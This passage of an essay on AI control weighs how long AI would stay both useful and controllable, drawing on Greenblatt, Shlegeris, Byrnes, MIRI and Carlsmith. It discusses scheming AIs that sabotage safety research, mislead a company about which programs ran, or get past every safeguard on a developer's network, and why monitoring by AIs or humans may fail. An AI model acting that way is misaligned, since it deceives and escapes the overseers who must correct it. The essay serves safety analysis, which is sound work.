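| 0.7 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | about 20 |

These inputs are invented. When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over ten months, which shows only that it must break down as software approaches some limit.

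The starting pace matters as much as r does. Software efficiency has recently risen about fourfold a year, or doubled every six months, so a first doubling in three months is only twice as fast as usual. If automation made research 20 times as fast, the first doubling would take about nine days, and all four would take between three weeks and two months, depending on which r in the table is right. The two-month figure is for the case where each doubling takes longer than the last.

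### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's estimate is roughly twentyfold. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that the computing power a leading company might have around 2029 or 2030 could run the equivalent of 100 million human workers. He cut that number to a million because full automation needs AIs as good as the very best researchers, and each of those would use more computing power. AIs also work day and night, write faster, coordinate better and can pass easy subtasks to quicker models, so he converted the million into about 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a top human researcher.

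By then OpenAI might have 2,000 to 5,000 researchers, whom he counted as equivalent to a few hundred people of that quality. With all these inputs, his favoured version of the economic model gave a research speed 50 times today's. He found that hard to believe and lowered the estimate to about 20 times, or maybe a bit less, calling the whole exercise wild speculation.

At a steady 20 times the usual pace, software efficiency would improve by about ten orders of magnitude in a year. Greenblatt's median estimate was five or six orders of magnitude, because he expects progress to slow as the easier gains run out. He equated this with four or five years of AI progress at the ordinary rate, and thought most of it might come in the first six months. He was extremely uncertain. At his 25th percentile, progress is barely faster than before automation, and at his 75th or 80th it is "completely insane".

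Part of this uncertainty is about how efficient software can get. Greenblatt noted that a human brain may use about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, while he expected that training the first AI to match top researchers would take about 10^28. That leaves room for about four orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Brains are presumably not the best possible learners, and his median estimate for the total possible improvement was about nine orders of magnitude.

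The Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also relies on a guess about this limit. It runs a model many times with different assumptions, and its figures for how far software could improve beyond the brain come from interviews. In the discussion below the post, the author called these figures especially speculative. He also accepted the criticism that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

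For control, though, the limit on software improvement matters less than the first few months. AI would probably become uncontrollable near the beginning, whether software can improve by six orders of magnitude or twelve. How soon that happens depends on the starting speed and r.

Greenblatt's median had hardly changed by 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031 and, as before, four or five years of progress in the year after it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that chips would not improve much in a single year, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference. Greenblatt estimated that five years of overall progress would require about eight years of algorithmic progress. In Patel's example, a company with the hardware that trained GPT-3 would have to end the year with a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos, which used roughly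 a thousand times as much computing power.

### Would research run out of computing power?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company that automates its research gets much more labour but no more chips, so the automated researchers may spend their time waiting for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took up the other 10 per cent.

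How bad the shortage would be depends on how well labour can replace chips. Greenblatt used a Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics, in which each can partly replace the other. If the two count equally in it, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips produces ten times as much research. But if every useful idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour soon adds no further research.

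In the standard model, such a bottleneck weakens the loop. If r = 2, the fastest case in the table, and labour and chips count equally, doubling software efficiency still gives the company twice as many AI researchers, but research speeds up only by a factor of about 1.4. The next doubling also needs about 1.4 times as much research, so it takes exactly as long as the last one. The four doublings take 12 months instead of 8.

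Patel argued from recent history that computing power is a bottleneck. Many capable people were trying to make language models reason in 2022, and the methods that eventually worked could probably have given interesting results on a model as small as GPT-3. Yet the breakthrough came only after companies had far more computing power. If ideas had been the main constraint, so many capable people would probably have succeeded sooner. Greenblatt replied that a large enough experiment can succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings, so researchers who made fewer mistakes could have managed with less computing power.

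That is plausible, and AI companies already choose to train smaller models so that they can run more rounds of experiments. But Greenblatt said that, within AI research, automation is most likely to struggle with decisions about very large experiments. A company can run only a few of those, so its AIs have little to learn from.

Nobody knows how strong the bottleneck is. Greenblatt would like Google to search its records for teams that accidentally got more or less computing power than planned, and see how their progress changed. He would also like Google to limit some researchers to as few chips each as AI researchers would have. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to estimate from price changes how well labour replaces computing power, but their result was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least ask their research managers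 how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

A shortage of chips would also slow safety research, which needs them for experiments. If it slowed safety and capabilities research equally, the developer would get through about as much safety research before AI became uncontrollable as it would have without the shortage. The developer would still be better off, because people would have more months for the steps that only they can do.

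### Patel's other doubts

Patel also doubted that AIs could do without human experts. He credited much of the recent AI progress to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that pays specialists to put their judgement into training material. A company whose AIs made five years of progress in one year could hardly hire five years' worth of lawyers and engineers in that time.

Greenblatt thought companies had gained more from learning what training material to build, and from using AIs to build it, than from hiring more experts. He guessed that they spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5 per cent of world output, but the economy would stop without it. He was right that a small share of spending can be essential, but that doesn't settle whether AIs could supply the material themselves, which is what they disagree about.

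He also worried that the easy discoveries would be gone by 2030. Progress would then depend on deep new ideas, and AIs had so far been better at settling specific mathematical questions than at founding new fields. Greenblatt thinks machine learning is much shallower than mathematics. He thinks most advances come from patient tinkering, and that researchers can add one improvement to another and measure the result as they go.

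Patel pressed hardest on whether AI progress would transfer from one kind of task to another. AIs improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a small model train faster. It is much harder to check whether an AI would be good at running a company or getting a bill through Congress, and five years of progress on the first kind of task may bring much less on the second. Greenblatt expects a fair amount of transfer. He added that AIs superb at research and engineering could transform the world even if they were poor at politics.

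If Patel is right about transfer, the wider economy will change more slowly than Greenblatt expects, but that may not leave much more time for work on control. The result of breaking into a computer system can be checked, so AIs are likely to get better at hacking as they get better at coding and AI research. Persuasion is harder to check and might improve more slowly, which would help. But a developer could still have an AI that is very bad at negotiating yet able to get past every safeguard on the developer's network.

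Cunningham and colleagues' models also allow for AI to get rapidly better at the narrow set of skills that improve algorithms while its broader usefulness grows at the old pace.

Patel had long been sceptical of rapid self-improvement, but after the conversation he wrote that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that it was plausible.

### Has the acceleration started?

By 2026 AIs were doing enough research work for economists to attempt a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, where it would keep speeding up even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips. Three numbers multiplied together have to come to more than 1:

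return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The first number is r from the standard model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing growth rates. Software efficiency has been tripling each year, and the staff and chips used to improve it have roughly tripled each year too, which gives an r of about 1.

For the last number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, and get about 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle number then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, meaning that each extra point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

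They roughly estimate that it has made research about 9 per cent more productive per point since coding agents appeared. The standard model assumes that doubling the efficiency of software doubles the pace of research, which would require a figure of 15 per cent. At 9 per cent, it raises the pace by only about half. With r at 1 and nothing else growing, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last. Progress has not slowed down because staff and chips have kept growing.

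By this estimate, AI's contribution to its own progress in September 2026 was too small to make that progress accelerate unaided. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

The calculation is also very sensitive to its inputs. One estimate they list puts the growth of software efficiency over the whole training process at tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which AI would already have passed. Another estimate, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent.

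Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than efficiency, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues keep their figure because they suspect AI coding work is still a small part of research spending, but no company has published the numbers.

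The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain, since it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times in a document published with Mythos Preview. Engineers may misjudge their productivity, and writing code is only one part of research. In direct tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours at making programs run better, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

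Even below the threshold, AI could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI is good at improving only one. If AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by half, and further progress would depend on people improving the other. The spurt would be small in economic terms, but one sudden doubling of efficiency might be too much for a developer whose safeguards can barely handle its newest model.

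An estimate from 2026 is also a weak guide to the period after full automation. While people still do essential parts of the research, their pace limits what better AI can add. Once AI can do those parts too, that limit disappears, and the response of research to capability could jump well above 9 per cent, though it may not if the real constraint is chips or data.

### Oversight at human speed

If Greenblatt's median is right, AI would make five years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In the earlier example, a developer needed three months to set up its safeguards. In that time, AI would advance as much as it now does in 15 months, or more if most of the year's progress comes early. Safeguards designed for the model available at the start would be more than a year out of date, by today's standards, by the time they were ready.

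The same arithmetic gives a rough length for the controllable period. That length is the range between the first useful AI and the first uncontrollable one, measured in years of ordinary progress, divided by how many times faster than usual AI is improving. Nobody knows how wide that range is, so the widths below are only examples.

| Width of the range | Usual pace | Twice as fast | Five times | Ten times |
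|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of progress | 12 months | 6 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 12 months | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 years | 48 months | 24 months | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |

The safety work in the earlier example took 15 months. If AI progress ran at five times the usual pace, the useful range would have to span more than six years of progress at the usual pace to leave enough time for that work. At the usual pace, which is close to Greenblatt's 25th percentile, it would have to span only 15 months. Control therefore has a fairly comfortable amount of time in the slowest quarter of his forecast. In much of the rest, it needs the useful range to be very wide, the safety work to be much smaller, or developers to hold back.

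Because people can't read everything, Shlegeris's plan would have other AIs check each action first and pass on the most suspicious ones, with a person seeing a case only after several rounds of this. That deals with the volume of work, but the human review still takes time. If the staff need a week to investigate an incident and leave the other copies running, each of those copies does about 15 weeks of work in that time.

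A developer could cut that delay by letting AIs handle more of the investigation themselves. It would then depend more heavily on the models it trusts, and fast progress leaves those further behind the newest model. It also can't simply have copies of the newest model check each other, because they are probably either all scheming or all honest. Shlegeris pointed out that at a company like Google, by contrast, perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of employees are spies, so a second employee can usually be relied on to check the first.

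Greenblatt doesn't think control could last through the whole intelligence explosion. He told 80,000 Hours that control seemed very plausible for the initial stage of automation if the developer slowed down somewhat, and that it might even work at full speed. With clever strategies, some devised by AIs that were themselves guarded against sabotage, it might last until AI was somewhat beyond human ability. He was pretty sceptical that it would work after several more years' worth of progress. By then AIs might be directing laboratory experiments that nobody on the staff understood, and so much would be happening so quickly that they could mislead the company even about which programs had run on its own computers.

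## What if capability jumps instead of growing in steps?

Every estimate of how long control could last assumes that AI spends some time in the range where it is both useful and controllable. A large enough jump would skip that range. Preparing safeguards in advance wouldn't help, because there would be no model on which they were any use.

### A new kind of AI

The most detailed case for such a jump is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes studies how the brain works in order to make future AI safe. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, and thinks it will then take very little research to get from an AI that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence.

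His guess is 0 to 30 person-years. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the calendar time. At the lower limit, a single training run takes the AI past both levels, perhaps in the same week. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research going into the same gap.

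Byrnes starts from the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, and it differs little from a chimpanzee's. Yet the same design has let people invent farming, science and computers, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and nobody has found yet. He argues that an AI with this core could teach itself almost any job, just as a person can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning their brain.

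That would make a very powerful AI possible, but it doesn't explain why there would be a jump. Byrnes explains the jump by how the AI would learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which made them useful early. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

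Byrnes thinks most people would ignore the new AI until it did something language models couldn't, and that by then its developers would have solved nearly every problem between it and superintelligence. He challenges anyone who expects a smoother transition to name a bottleneck that would let the AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of further work.

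People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think that AI will get harder to improve, but that AIs doing research will increase the total effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once somebody has the right algorithm. The takeoff he describes would be fast even if AIs did no AI research, so a shortage of chips for automated researchers would do little to slow it.

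If he is right, control fails for several reasons. The developers may never use the new AI for real work, even internally, before it becomes superintelligent. As soon as it is good enough to help with alignment research, it can easily invent a superintelligence, because that takes only a little more tinkering, while alignment takes new ideas. Tests of its abilities would soon be out of date because it would keep learning afterward.

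The developer might not even be a large company with a security team. Byrnes guesses that such an AI could be trained from scratch to human level on one gaming graphics card or something like it. Once the method was public, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. He therefore doesn't expect the plans of Carlsmith and other proponents of control to work. If the method gets out, takeoff becomes even faster and nobody has time to get anything done, but if the developers keep it secret, hardly anyone else can study the AI or judge the risk.

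### Would weaker versions come first?

Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of AI would have weaker versions too. Before anyone finds the most efficient form of the algorithm, somebody will have a less efficient one. Developers could combine that version with language models, so it would add to existing trends and perhaps speed them up, rather than make everything before it irrelevant overnight. This is Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions, and Greenblatt pointed out that much of it applies to any kind of AI.

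Greenblatt also expects the first versions to need enormous amounts of computing power. Efficiency would then be the bottleneck that Byrnes asks for. Suppose the first version needs a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. It would already beat people at some tasks, but its developers would still have to make it a thousand times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a brain. Greenblatt thinks this would take a while, and that the supply of chips might hold them back. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

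A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings. If AI software efficiency doubled every six months, as it has recently, that would take five years. If automated research went 20 times as fast, it would take three months. So even if Greenblatt is right that intermediate systems would exist, they might not be the most advanced systems for long.

Byrnes doesn't accept that a new kind of AI would improve in this way. In a July 2026 note, he calls the usual story of language models getting steadily more efficient somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to their reliance on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. Greenblatt doubts that a simple core means quick progress. He said a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet getting them to their present level took many years of research.

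They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to train early brain-like AIs on huge amounts of human work, which would make them useful while they were still fairly weak. Byrnes thinks this training would hinder them. If a module in a smart woman's brain made her repeat whatever she heard others say in the same situation, he argues, she would probably understand less, because she would no longer stop to ask what they meant. He expects any AI that learns partly by imitation to be no better than a language model.

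Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat their training data. Training them on random computer code makes them better at all kinds of other tasks, and people learn by imitation as well. His argument depends only on developers finding some way to use human data. They have a strong incentive to try, since it would give them a useful product sooner.

The history of Go gives each view some support. Greenblatt noted that programs took many years to get through the human range at Go and chess, and that developers could get quite close to human level by using human games and rules of thumb. He estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. But he also cited a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, that seems to have gone in 25 hours, from its 15th to its 40th, from about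 the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. There were versions at every level in between, but anyone who wanted to study one would have had to save it or stop the run.

Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm can't be all or nothing, because evolution had to build it from changes that were each useful. The reply was that researchers may not assemble the parts in evolution's order. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder ones, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

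But control doesn't require the new kind of AI to have useful weak versions, because language models could do the useful work before it arrives. Byrnes himself loosely compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, if this comparison holds, language models would automate a substantial part of human work before anything overtook them. A developer could then control those models and use them to prepare for whatever came next.

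Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become transformatively useful. He thinks they will remain research tools, like search engines or programming software. His argument therefore rules out control only if language models level off before that point and their successor then jumps in capability. If they do become that useful, there is still a controllable period before the jump ends it.

Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance to the classic version of a jump, in which a small team with fewer than about 32 advanced AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence in under two weeks. He put the chance of a sudden gain worth at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10 per cent before AIs can fully automate AI research, and about 20 per cent at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. A jump of exactly two years could skip a useful range spanning one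 year of progress, but not one spanning four.

He added that most of his work makes no strong assumption about what kind of AI comes next, but does assume a relatively slow takeoff, meaning roughly six months to a few years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count part of that range as fast.

### How long would AI stay near human level?

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason to expect rapid progress even without a new kind of AI. MIRI, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. Once computers can do a task at all, they usually end up doing it far better and faster than people. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

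MIRI also points to the advantages of computer hardware over the brain. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power simply by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. Developers can also redesign an AI quickly, and an AI may be able to redesign itself. MIRI concludes that AI is much less likely to get stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists.

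These are good reasons to expect AI to surpass people, but they don't show how long it will take. Transistors were already much faster than neurons throughout the years when computers played Go badly. The year that MIRI cites covers only the professional part of the human range, and most of that range is amateurs and beginners. Even if AI spent only a year near human level, that wouldn't be a jump, because a developer would still have models to control, though it would have to work quickly.

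Shlegeris objected to *The Problem* on this point. Someone who had edited the text offered to say instead that people usually can't compete with AI for more than a handful of years once it becomes competitive. Shlegeris thought this apparently small change would greatly complicate the argument. Suppose AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before any wildly superhuman ones. They would make it far more obvious that AI was a huge deal, and might serve as a warning. They could do a lot of research, including on alignment, and people could study them to find out when AIs become badly misaligned. Developers could probably also control them, and use them for tasks they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence.

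The editor agreed that control is more likely to work if progress is gradual, but doubted that people would make the necessary breakthroughs in time, even with three years of near-human AI. Each hopeful scenario for those years seemed unlikely, and if one failed, the others probably would too. One critic of the document, by contrast, guessed that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Part of Shlegeris's complaint was that MIRI should have discussed the extra years because they would change the situation so much, even if they wouldn't save anyone.

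MIRI also argues that many alignment problems don't appear in AIs too weak to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the "first critical try", with little time to iterate. Critics replied that the argument doesn't hold if AI improves slowly. A defender of the argument compared AI to a dragon raised in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and whatever its keepers learned while it was small will then have to work the first time.

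The answer was that this is a reason to think the lessons could fail, but not that they probably will. AIs may start plotting against people at a very different level of capability from the one at which they could win. If they start at a much lower level, people can study the problem and test remedies while the AIs are still weak. If they start at a much higher level, people can get help from highly capable AIs that aren't plotting. But very fast progress could leave little time for either.

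AI that is too capable to restrain is mainly a problem for alignment and the handover. Control is only about getting useful work out of AI while developers can still restrain it, so it depends on AI spending some time at a capability level where that is possible.

### What each of them expects to see

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to remain obscure until two years or less before superintelligence, perhaps with a few profitable uses in fields like robotics. The wider world would have better chips and cheaper, more common language models, but would otherwise look much as it did when he wrote. World output wouldn't double over four years beforehand, as it does in Christiano's slow takeoff. Language models would never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. In 2025 he thought the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

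Greenblatt expects a series of inefficient prototypes on very large clusters, with heavy investment and growing economic effects. He counts the huge investment in AI so far as about two-to-one evidence for his view, because people who expected a sudden takeoff from a small project had no particular reason to predict it. Evidence of that strength would lower a 50 per cent belief in such a takeoff to about 33 per cent, but a 90 per cent belief only to about 82 per cent.

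Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before the jump, so it is hard to find stronger evidence by looking for it. Language models are easier to watch. Greenblatt thought that if AI fully automates AI research before 2035, there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models will have been the main route. If language models do turn out to be the main route, Byrnes was wrong about their limits, and control will have the useful systems it needs. By 2026 language models were already speeding up AI research, though people still did essential parts of it.

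Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that no jump like Byrnes's will happen. Its plan includes safeguards in case a model is misaligned. One of the plan's assumptions is approximate continuity, roughly that general AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If that holds, researchers can test the approach on each generation of AI and correct it before the next.

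DeepMind measures continuity against those inputs, not calendar time. It explicitly allows for the possibility that AIs take over the research, total effort multiplies within months, and capability rises sharply. Byrnes's scenario does violate the assumption, because 30 person-years of work is a tiny input for such an enormous gain. Control needs much the same assumption, but it also needs developers to build models close enough together, since even smooth progress can leave large capability gaps between them.

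### A jump in one skill

A narrower jump could also defeat control, if an otherwise unremarkable AI became wildly superhuman at hacking or persuasion without anybody noticing. Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research consider two ways this could happen. First, developers could train the AI to be superhuman at something dangerous, though the two researchers think this is probably unnecessary because the most valuable safety projects don't require it. Second, the skill could appear as a by-product of training for something else. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call this "a serious concern" but think it's unlikely.

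Writing in 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris gave three reasons. The few dangerous skills probably improve along with general ability, as long as developers don't train the AI on them much more than on the work they want it to do. Developers probably won't need to train mostly on a dangerous skill to make an AI generally capable. And at the time, language models' strengths and weaknesses on fairly broad tasks, such as programming and writing essays, weren't wildly different from people's. Greenblatt and Shlegeris admitted they had few data points for this last reason, because AI had only recently become good enough to compare.

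By 2026 AI's resemblance to people looked weaker. The models that Cunningham and colleagues described could generally beat people at making programs run better, but often failed at complicated debugging. A person that good at the first task would probably be reasonably good at the second. In *The Problem*, MIRI had predicted that weak AIs would show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills.

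The claim that dangerous skills improve along with general ability holds up better, at least for hacking. An AI that is superb at breaking into computers will probably also be a superb programmer, so a developer who sees one skill improving has reason to test for the other. But this isn't enough for the argument, because an AI needs more than programming skill to be useful for safety research. If Patel is right that AIs improve fastest at work a computer can check, their hacking may improve faster than their judgement about which research is worth doing. A model might then become uncontrollable before it was transformatively useful, even if every skill improved steadily.

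Being wildly superhuman in Redwood Research's sense requires much more than beating people at making a program run better, and none of this shows that an AI has reached that level. The 2026 results weaken one reason for thinking this unlikely, but they don't show that it is likely.

Uneven skills also make it harder to decide which models to trust. In the interview with Filan, Shlegeris said he trusted GPT-4 partly because its answers to questions about seizing power weren't very smart, and were about as good as its answers to many other questions. He wished he had a better reason. A developer can learn a lot about an AI's dangerous skills by watching it do ordinary work if all its skills are at a similar level. Otherwise, the developer has to test each dangerous skill separately in every new model, including the models it wants to use as monitors. Those tests are least reliable when a model's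 skill is far beyond the testers' own, which is the case that matters most here.

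## Can developers slow down to gain the time?

The controllable period ends when somebody builds an uncontrollable AI, and people decide whether and when to do that. Proponents of control therefore treat the length of the period as partly a choice. A company that improves its AI as fast as it can may pass through the useful range in a few months. If it stops training stronger models once inside the range, it can stay there until it decides to move on or competition forces it to.

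### Spending a lead

In 2024, Redwood Research proposed putting off uncontrollable AI for as long as possible while still building and using controllable AI. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that a small group of leading developers would reach transformatively useful AI one to three years before anyone else could create large risks. If every member of that group kept its AIs under control, the delay might be enough. The safety work in the earlier example took 15 months, which is near the bottom of their range.

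Greenblatt and Shlegeris also hoped control would give developers a fairly clear point at which to stop, since testers can check whether a model can beat its safeguards. They thought political support for safety would be only somewhat harder to turn into delay than into money or computing power. That was optimistic, because a company may be able to spend more on safety without falling behind its competitors, but may fall behind if it waits.

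The useful AIs could then help extend the delay by assessing risks in a form that outsiders can follow, helping governments enforce rules on AI development, and designing better ways to track computing power. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought the main reason to rush to wildly superhuman AI was that somebody else might be building it. They thought that without such a competitor, developers could wait decades to build it.

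In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt on AI Control, Timelines, and Slowing Down Around Human-Level AI*, Greenblatt explained why he would rather delay when AI is around human level than earlier. If developers can delay for only a limited time, the delay is more useful once they have powerful AIs to work with. Six extra weeks yield 12 weeks' worth of research at human pace if AI doubles the speed of research, but about three and a half years' worth if AI makes it 30 times faster.

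He also expected people to agree more easily by then. Many who aren't worried today doubt that AI will get so far so soon, and they might change their minds when they saw it happen. Developers could also use their AIs to build demonstrations of what more advanced systems might do. These would strengthen the case for waiting if they looked bad, and provide some evidence that it was safe to go on if they looked good. But Greenblatt recognised that the first powerful AIs might cause serious trouble straight away, in which case the delay should have come sooner.

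### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt's 2025 post on Plans A, B, C and D has a plan for each level of political will. Plan A assumes enough support for a strong international agreement under which everyone slows down for years. Plan B assumes that the US government makes extending American companies' lead a national priority, and that the companies can use much of that lead for safety. In Plan C, the government does little, and the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety. In Plan D, the leading company isn't willing to give up much of its lead, and a small group of worried employees does what it can.

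Developers could use control under any of these plans. Greenblatt told the Future of Life Institute that the techniques are separable from his overall plan and would fit into many others. But developers would have very different amounts of time under each plan. Even nine months would be too short for the work in the earlier example, so under Plan C they would need a faster AI, a smaller research task or a good deal of preparation. Under Plan D, they could not count on any deliberate delay.

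Greenblatt doesn't recommend the harder plans. He thought relying on control while pressing ahead would probably not be the best strategy for society, though it might be the best one open to a single company that was also trying to coordinate with others. He often has in mind reasonable but rushed developers who can't reach an acceptable level of risk because of pressure from competitors or their government. Control is a way for them to reduce the danger.

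### Bushnaq's objection

The AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq asked Shlegeris what would stop companies from using the same AIs to build superintelligence. If control lets a company get useful research out of its AIs, the company will presumably use them for capabilities research at least as eagerly as for safety research. Both would then speed up, so safety research would be no closer to finishing in time.

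The earlier arithmetic supports his view. Suppose again that the useful range spans two years of ordinary progress and that the developer needs three months of setup.

| Pace of capability research | Pace of safety research | Length of the controllable period | Safety research done, at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 24 months | 21 months |
| 4 times | 4 times | 6 months | 12 months |
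| 8 times | 8 times | 3 months | None |
| 2 times | 8 times | 12 months | 6 years |

When AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the developer gets less safety research done than it would have without AI, because setup takes up a larger share of the shorter period. If the developer finished setup beforehand, it would do 24 months' worth of safety research in each of the first three cases. AI helps only when it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

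Bushnaq also thought that control could make things worse. If early AIs schemed so much that nobody could get useful work out of them, companies would have an obvious reason to hesitate before building smarter ones. Control could remove that reason by making the schemers productive.

Shlegeris replied that the objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options early in an intelligence explosion, though he added that this didn't make it wrong. Bushnaq agreed that the objection was general, and said it applied to most alignment plans that don't include a pause. Shlegeris said that control isn't a complete plan and isn't presented as one. He sees it as a research direction that makes the situation safer, and he thinks it's a good bet to look for methods that let developers get more use out of AI for the same risk.

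Greenblatt distinguished two problems. The first is getting useful work out of scheming AIs that may sabotage it. The second is getting useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming, where the main difficulty may be checking their output. Work on the first problem speeds up the development of superintelligence only to the extent that scheming AIs would otherwise have sabotaged it.

It is unclear how much scheming AIs would sabotage capability research. Another participant suggested that they would be more likely to hold back on safety research, in which case preventing sabotage would help safety more than capabilities. Bushnaq wasn't convinced, because a superintelligence might be as dangerous to earlier AIs as to people, so those AIs might want to delay it too. The reply was that sabotage of capability research may be harder to hide, since that research has clearer measures of success.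 If so, companies would get much of their capability research done with or without control, and control would mainly affect safety research.

That is a fair answer to the claim that control makes things worse, but it doesn't show how a developer gets from equal speed-ups to the last line of the table. To get there, the developer has to put more of its AIs' labour into safety or limit their work on capabilities, and using control doesn't ensure that it will do either. The 2024 post did include the step that Bushnaq found missing, a proposal that developers hold off on uncontrollable AI, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris presented this as a hope. Control can help a developer that wants to slow down make good use of the time, but if the developer doesn't want to, control will make the race safer without slowing it.

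### When restraint is feasible

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, distinguishes slowing down alone from slowing down together. A company acting alone can "burn" its lead by going more slowly until its rivals have almost caught up, or it can drop out of the race and put more of its effort into safety research that everyone can use. But burning a lead gains no more time than the length of the lead, and dropping out leaves the dangerous work to the companies still in the race.

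People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if the rival does, but 10 per cent if neither rushes.

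Suppose a country values a future it leads at 1, extinction at 0, and a future that neither it nor its rival dominates at v. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9v. The country should then hold back if v is more than about 0.56, so it can prefer winning by a fairly wide margin and still have reason to wait. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too. A country that assumes its rival will rush may therefore cause the race it fears. The argument fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will rush anyway.

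Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within a country. Governments already require airlines and nuclear power stations to provide evidence of safety, and they can make all the companies in a country slow down at once, so that none falls behind the others. Coordinating a slowdown between countries is much harder, because no government has authority over all the competitors and each has reason to suspect the others of cheating.

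An international agreement could start with computer chips, because a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and the large data centres that use them are difficult to hide. Better algorithms are much harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate that they halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would need about four and a half. If the halving took six months, the first project would need only 20 months. A pause might slow the progress of algorithms, since fewer people would work on them with fewer chips, but a project that automated its research might speed that progress up.

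Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades. A few years would be plenty for the 15 months of work in the earlier example.

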